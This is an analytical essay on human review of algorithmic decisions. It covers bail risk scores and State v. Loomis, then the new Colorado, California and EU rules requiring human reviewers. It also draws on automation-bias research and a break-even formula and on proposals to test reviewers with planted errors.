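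For new crimes of any kind, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the commissioners did better than the PSA alone only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a crime by someone on a signature bond. Below that, the data favoured neither. The longer 2024 version of their paper puts the figure for violent crime at 0.35, because so few defendants commit one that nearly all the extra bail would be unnecessary. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who accepts those estimates should treat the comparison for new crimes of any kind as undecided. Someone who thinks it far worse to jail an innocent person than to release a guilty one should prefer the commissioners. More data would narrow the undecided range but would not settle which of these views a county should adopt.

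### Whether software should have to explain more than a judge

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold software to a double standard. A judge cannot describe what happened in her brain when she set bail, but people accept her explanation that the defendant has missed court before. They think software should also give everyday reasons of this kind, and that nobody should demand a complete account of its inner workings, since no human could give one of their own.

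Research on judges shows that the reasons they give are often a poor guide to how they decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a 2001 experiment, a rule with only two factors best accounted for about three-quarters of the participants' bail decisions.

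The usual reply is that a judge's reasons are useful even when they are not the real causes of her decision. A higher court can check whether a stated reason is lawful and supported by the evidence, and reverse her if not. She also has to find a reason she can defend in public, which rules out some decisions. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, and a score cannot be held accountable in this way.

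The reply is persuasive for a written judgment, but much less so for many bail hearings. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from the file before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender offered only perfunctory information. Judges are also held accountable mostly for releasing people who reoffend. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that this mistake has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Even when an appeal court corrects a judge's reasoning, it cannot show her that the people she jailed would have been harmless if released.

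Zerilli and colleagues are right that a model need not be more transparent than a human mind, but their argument does not excuse secrecy. A judge is not allowed to refuse to explain a sentence on the grounds that her reasons are a trade secret. Software can also be tested in a way that judges can't, because anyone with access can change one fact about a defendant and run it again. A defence lawyer can do this by hand with the PSA, whose factors and points are public, but not with COMPAS, whose formula is secret.

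The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered that problem in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy without knowing how Northpointe calculated them, and that using a score based on groups of people denied him an individual sentence.

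The court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. It thought Loomis had enough opportunity to challenge the score because he could check his own answers and the public records behind it. It also required each score to come with a written warning that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about how it classifies minority offenders.

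A judge can easily meet these conditions without changing any decision. If the score has influenced her, she can nearly always find other reasons in the file, as the language models that screened CVs did. She is warned to be careful, but not told whether the score is too high or too low, or by how much. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court itself had struggled to understand COMPAS. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers.

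## Laws that require a human reviewer: Colorado, California and the European Union

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado who are turned down by an employer, landlord or lender with the help of software will usually be able to ask for a person to reconsider the decision. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, and the European Union will require human oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027. Lawmakers in all three places expect human reviewers to improve the results, an expectation that needs checking because most of the judges who overruled risk scores in bail cases made the results worse.

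### When Colorado's law applies

Colorado's first law on automated decisions, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repeals and re-enacts that law with new requirements (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers now have much narrower duties, mainly to tell deployers what a tool is for and where it fails. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool, explain refusals and offer a review.

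The law covers decisions on jobs, housing, lending, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. But in October the Department of Law said that the law does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). On that reading, the law would not require a Colorado agency that ran a system like Michigan's MiDAS to offer anyone a review.

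Colorado's law covers a tool only if it "materially influences" a decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it on 6 May, a tool does this if its output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants or narrowing the options. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that a company cannot avoid the law just by having a person review each output.

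The Department adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruiting, quotes them in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about an applicant, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so.

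In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies to her, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

### When the software and the recruiter agree

Companies and consumer groups disagreed about this presumption. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools do not materially influence a decision when a human keeps full authority over it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the presumption should be narrower. The privacy group EPIC and two allies urged the Department to strengthen its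 rules.

The August draft applied the presumption only when the tool's output was consistent with the outcome, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). But agreement is weak evidence that the tool influenced the decision. Suppose a recruiter and a tool each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of applicants even if the recruiter never sees the tool's output, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If each were right 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5%. A presumption based on agreement therefore applies most often when both the recruiter and the tool are accurate.

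In the adopted text that Staney quotes, it is enough for the manager to see the score, whatever they decide. But the rules count a decision that went against the software's output as evidence for the employer. This gives recruiters a reason to overrule the software occasionally just to create that evidence, which will make hiring worse if the software is right more often than they are.

Even so, it makes sense for the employer to carry the burden of proof. An applicant cannot find out what the recruiter read or how long she spent on it, but the employer can record both. A mistaken presumption also does limited harm, because it only determines whether the employer must send notices and offer reviews, not whether the employer discriminated.

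### The right to a review

After refusing an applicant, a company has 30 days to explain the software's role in the decision. If the applicant asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, Staney reports, and AI may not assist in the review. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and may not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also know the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it, though developers can keep their code and model weights secret.

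These duties would have helped Mary Louis, who could not appeal her SafeRent score. A Colorado landlord will need a reviewer who can override the score and who considers evidence such as her references and housing voucher. She still could not have made anyone correct the score, because the right to correct personal data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

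The deadlines suit lending better than hiring or renting. An applicant who gets the explanation on day 30 and immediately asks for a review may wait until about day 75 for the result. A lender can still make the loan then, but most employers will have filled the job and most landlords will have let the flat.

A company can refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable". When deciding, it must consider the potential harm to the consumer, the cost, the technical feasibility and whether it has qualified staff (National Law Review, 2026). It must support a refusal with specific evidence. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, objected in September that companies might have only two months to hire and train reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and set up tracking.

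The running cost of human review looks manageable for a large employer. Suppose it rejects a million applicants a year, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 14 full-time staff. A small firm with nobody independent enough to review its decisions may have a better case for refusing a request.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds that until 2030 the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a problem before seeking penalties. An applicant cannot sue an employer for ignoring her request, although she can still sue for discrimination under existing state law.

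In such a suit, the Colorado General Assembly's text divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. In a case like Louis's, a Colorado court could divide the fault between SafeRent and the landlord if she first proved that the refusal was unlawful.

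### A law that nobody can enforce yet

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement at the request of xAI and the state (Colorado Politics, *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026). The order also covers any law that replaces the 2024 one.

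xAI has 28 days after the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Counting from 19 November, xAI has until 17 December. If it files, the act will probably take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it.

The company had claimed that the 2024 law's provisions on discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). It may need new arguments because the new act instead requires documents, notices and reviews.

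### How a human takes a tool outside California's rules

California's rules apply only to tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A tool used this way falls outside the rules. The hiring manager in the Colorado example, who uses interviews and work samples, would therefore probably take her employer outside California's rules, whereas in Colorado she would have to prove her independence to do so.

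The California rules also leave out many small businesses. A covered company must explain the tool before using it. It must also either let people opt out and use another process or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Employers do not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if they use the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

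That exception rewards employers for using valid tests, whereas New York's bias audits don't measure validity. An employer with a good study of how its test predicts performance has a strong claim to the exception. But rejected applicants then can neither opt out nor appeal, and even a test that works well on average makes mistakes.

### Oversight by design in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and some uses in the courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority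 and support.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but a high-risk system generally remains subject to the AI Act. A European lender that avoids Article 22 in this way may therefore still have to assign a trained person to oversee the system.

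The AI Act has a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people misjudge the same blurred photographs.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong outputs and spoil a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after review is

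(1 − c)e + f(1 − e)

This is lower than *e* only if

c·e > f(1 − e)

If the software decides 1,000 cases with a 10% error rate, it makes 100 errors. Reviewers who wrongly change 5% of the 900 correct outputs add 45 errors, so they must correct more than 45 of the original 100 to reduce the total. The table shows the share they must correct at other rates.

| Software's error rate | Reviewers spoil 1% of correct outputs | Spoil 5% | Spoil 10% |
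|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | 19% | 95% | Impossible |
| 10% | 9% | 45% | 90% |
| 30% | 2% | 12% | 23% |

Human review therefore helps most with software that is often wrong. Michigan later reversed most of MiDAS's fraud findings, and review could have helped a great deal if the state's investigators had not applied the same rules as the software. If software errs 2% of the time, reviewers who catch every mistake but also wrongly change 5% of the correct outputs introduce more errors than they fix.

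The calculation changes if wrongly refusing someone does three times as much harm as wrongly accepting someone. If 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, reviewers then need to correct only 15 of them to make up for 45 new wrong acceptances.

Colorado's reviews also have an advantage over checking every decision, because people who think the company made a mistake are more likely to ask for one. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and half of the wrongly refused and 10% of the rightly refused ask for a review. The reviewers get 140 cases, including 50 wrong refusals. If they correct 45% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturn 5% of the right ones, they fix about 22 errors and add 4 or 5, a net gain of 18. If they checked all 1,000 refusals at the same rates, they would fix 45 errors and add 45, for no net gain.

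This works only if applicants can tell that something went wrong. If right and wrong refusals look the same to them, people who were wrongly refused will ask for review no more often than people who were rightly refused, and the advantage disappears. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the Department of Law, argues that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can raise a useful objection.

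### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that software does not flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both mistakes with students in a simple flight simulator (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% of the same events for students without one. Those with the aid followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

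Experience helps reviewers catch an automated system's errors, but they still miss too many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
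|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

By the formula above, the very experienced radiologists would cut the error rate only from 30% to about 29%, and the inexperienced ones would raise it to 38%. If the system erred only 5% of the time and the very experienced radiologists behaved the same way, they would raise the error rate to nearly 20%. The second estimate is probably too high, since they would trust a better system more, and radiologists often disagree about the categories. But it shows how accurate a reviewer must be to improve on a system that rarely errs.

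*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

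The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so it now outperforms people on many more tasks. Most of the experiments also gave the person and the AI similar information, but a reviewer who hears from the applicant has information the AI lacks.

Newer experiments on hiring suggest that human reviewers are poor at catching bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without them, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time, whichever race it was. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending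 decisions. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view first. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The remedy raises both *c* and *f*, so it helps only where the software is wrong often enough.

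In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from the software's output, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt.

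Experiments support his first conclusion fairly well for people who check a stream of outputs against the same data. The evidence is much weaker for appeals, because few of these experiments included a person who objects and brings evidence.

### What a reviewer offers besides accuracy

A reviewer can learn facts that the software never had. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists became more accurate when they could read a patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The AI's predictions did not help them on average. Likewise, anyone who had met Mikhail Arroyo would have known that a withdrawn shoplifting charge showed little about what kind of tenant he would be after his accident.

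A human reviewer can also show mercy. A benefits officer may accept that a claimant broke a rule and still waive the penalty because the claimant was caring for a dying parent. The break-even formula would count this waiver as an error. Suppose that reviewers reverse 45 of 900 correct refusals, 20 out of mercy and 25 by mistake. If the merciful reversals don't count as errors, the reviewers need to correct only 25 of the software's 100 mistakes to break even, instead of 45. However, reviewers may show mercy mostly to people like themselves.

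People also value a hearing. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a work target. Students who could comment before the experimenter set the target thought the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only afterwards, when it could change nothing, still thought it fairer than did those who could not comment at all. This is a good reason to offer hearings, but also a reason to be suspicious of them, since a company could use reviews that never change a decision to make customers feel better about its decisions.

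A named reviewer gives the applicant someone who has to justify the decision. This is accountability in Bovens's sense only if someone, such as a manager, a court or Colorado's attorney general, can also impose consequences.

### Reviewers who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that these consequences can fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

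One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed them, although nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

A recruiter who approves a biased tool's recommendations one at a time may never see the bias, because it shows only in the totals. Colorado's rule that she must not "default" to the output could make her position worse if her employer treats it as her personal duty. The act puts the legal duty on the company, which must also give her information, training and authority. But her employer can still discipline her, so it would be fairer to judge her by whether she examined the evidence than by whether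 she caught an error nobody could have seen.

### Testing reviewers before relying on them

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show evidence that their form of human oversight works, and publish that evidence so that the public and its representatives can object. None of the three laws requires a deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

A company could estimate *c*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by planting errors. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A landlord could mix 50 files containing another person's criminal record into 1,000 applications. If reviewers caught 30 of them, the estimate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The landlord would also have to count how many correct outputs the reviewers reversed.

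Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the software errs once in 200 cases, a test with one error in every 20 will probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in normal work. A slower test that plants one or two errors a week would be more realistic.

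Planting mistakes works when the right answer is known, as with a wrong record or a miscalculated income. It cannot measure how well reviewers correct bad predictions, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done well. To measure this, a company could use a design that Ben-Michael and colleagues proposed for testing advice. It would send a random half of its borderline cases to reviewers and let the software alone decide the rest. If the reviewed half produces more good hires for the same number of openings, the company has evidence that review improves its hiring.
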